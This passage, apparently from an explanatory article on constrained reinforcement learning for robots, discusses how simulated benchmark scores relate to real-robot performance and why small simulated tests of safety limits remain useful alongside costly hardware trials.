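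*Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) found that several methods with high success in simulation did not work reliably on a real robot. The paper's own policies often did better on the robot than in simulation, because conditions varied more widely in the simulated tests than in the laboratory. A simulated score can therefore overestimate or underestimate performance on a real robot, depending on how hard the designers made the test.

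Some work on walking robots does measure the limits directly. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) reports joint speeds and accelerations from a real Unitree G1 humanoid, averaged over three runs. It also reports that changing one setting of the method reduced breaches but increased the error in walking speed from 0.30 to 0.35 metres per second. Three runs are enough to show that a policy moves smoothly, but too few to learn much about rare breaches.

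### Why small benchmarks are still useful

Hardware tests are slow, and researchers can rarely tell from a single test what caused its result. The H1's extra breaches could come from its unexpected mass, late force estimates or other differences from the simulator, and the total doesn't show how much each contributed. In simulation, a researcher can change the mass alone and count the breaches again.

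The tests can also start from identical conditions, whereas a walking robot never starts twice in exactly the same pose. Muraccioli and colleagues gave every controller the same 200 randomized starting positions, so differences between controllers could not come from easier starts.

Training in simulation is fast enough to try many variants. *SPiDR* could train a policy in under an hour on one graphics card. It tried eight values of n, the number of extra simulators, on three RWRL tasks and found that the limits held when n was at least eight. With five training runs for each combination, that makes 120 policies. Testing each one ten times on a robot, as *SPiDR* did with the Go1, would take 1,200 trials, many with policies that break the limit.

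Comparisons on that scale are possible on hardware, but they take a major effort. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 training runs on three kinds of robot to find which design choices make learning reliable. The runs showed that some widely used defaults can be harmful.

A small task can also be the first in a series of tests. *PPO-EAL* (2026) starts with a cart-pole that has limits on position and speed, then moves to simulated arms and walking robots, and ends with a real robot that assembles gears without further training. If a method can't keep a simulated cart on its rail, the researchers find out before they try it on a real robot, where it could break a gear.
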